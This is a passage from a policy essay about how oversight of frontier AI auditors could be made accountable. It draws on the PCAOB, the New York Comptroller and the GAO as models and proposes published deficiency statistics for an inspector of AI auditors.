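The chain of oversight usually ends with people who answer to voters or courts. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), for example, answers to the SEC, which answers to Congress. This does not guarantee competent oversight, and the attempt to abolish the PCAOB shows that politicians may want less of it. But the people at the top at least have to defend their actions in public.

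A chain of oversight can also be short if outsiders can easily check the evidence. When New York's Comptroller faulted the city's review of hiring audits, the finding was credible without a further inspector because anyone who doubted it could read the same audits. In frontier AI, this will work only for the public parts of the evidence, such as a published test method or a claim about a model already on sale.

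Where the work is secret, the public has to judge the inspector by its record. An inspector of AI auditors should publish how many assessments it reviewed, how it chose them, and how many had serious deficiencies, with separate figures for each auditor. The PCAOB's high deficiency rates embarrass accountants, but they are also evidence that its inspectors search thoroughly. If an inspector of AI auditors reported no deficiencies for five years in a field this new, it most likely was not searching for them. Congress could check by having the GAO repeat a few inspections each year, a small addition to the report the FRONTIER Act already assigns to the GAO.
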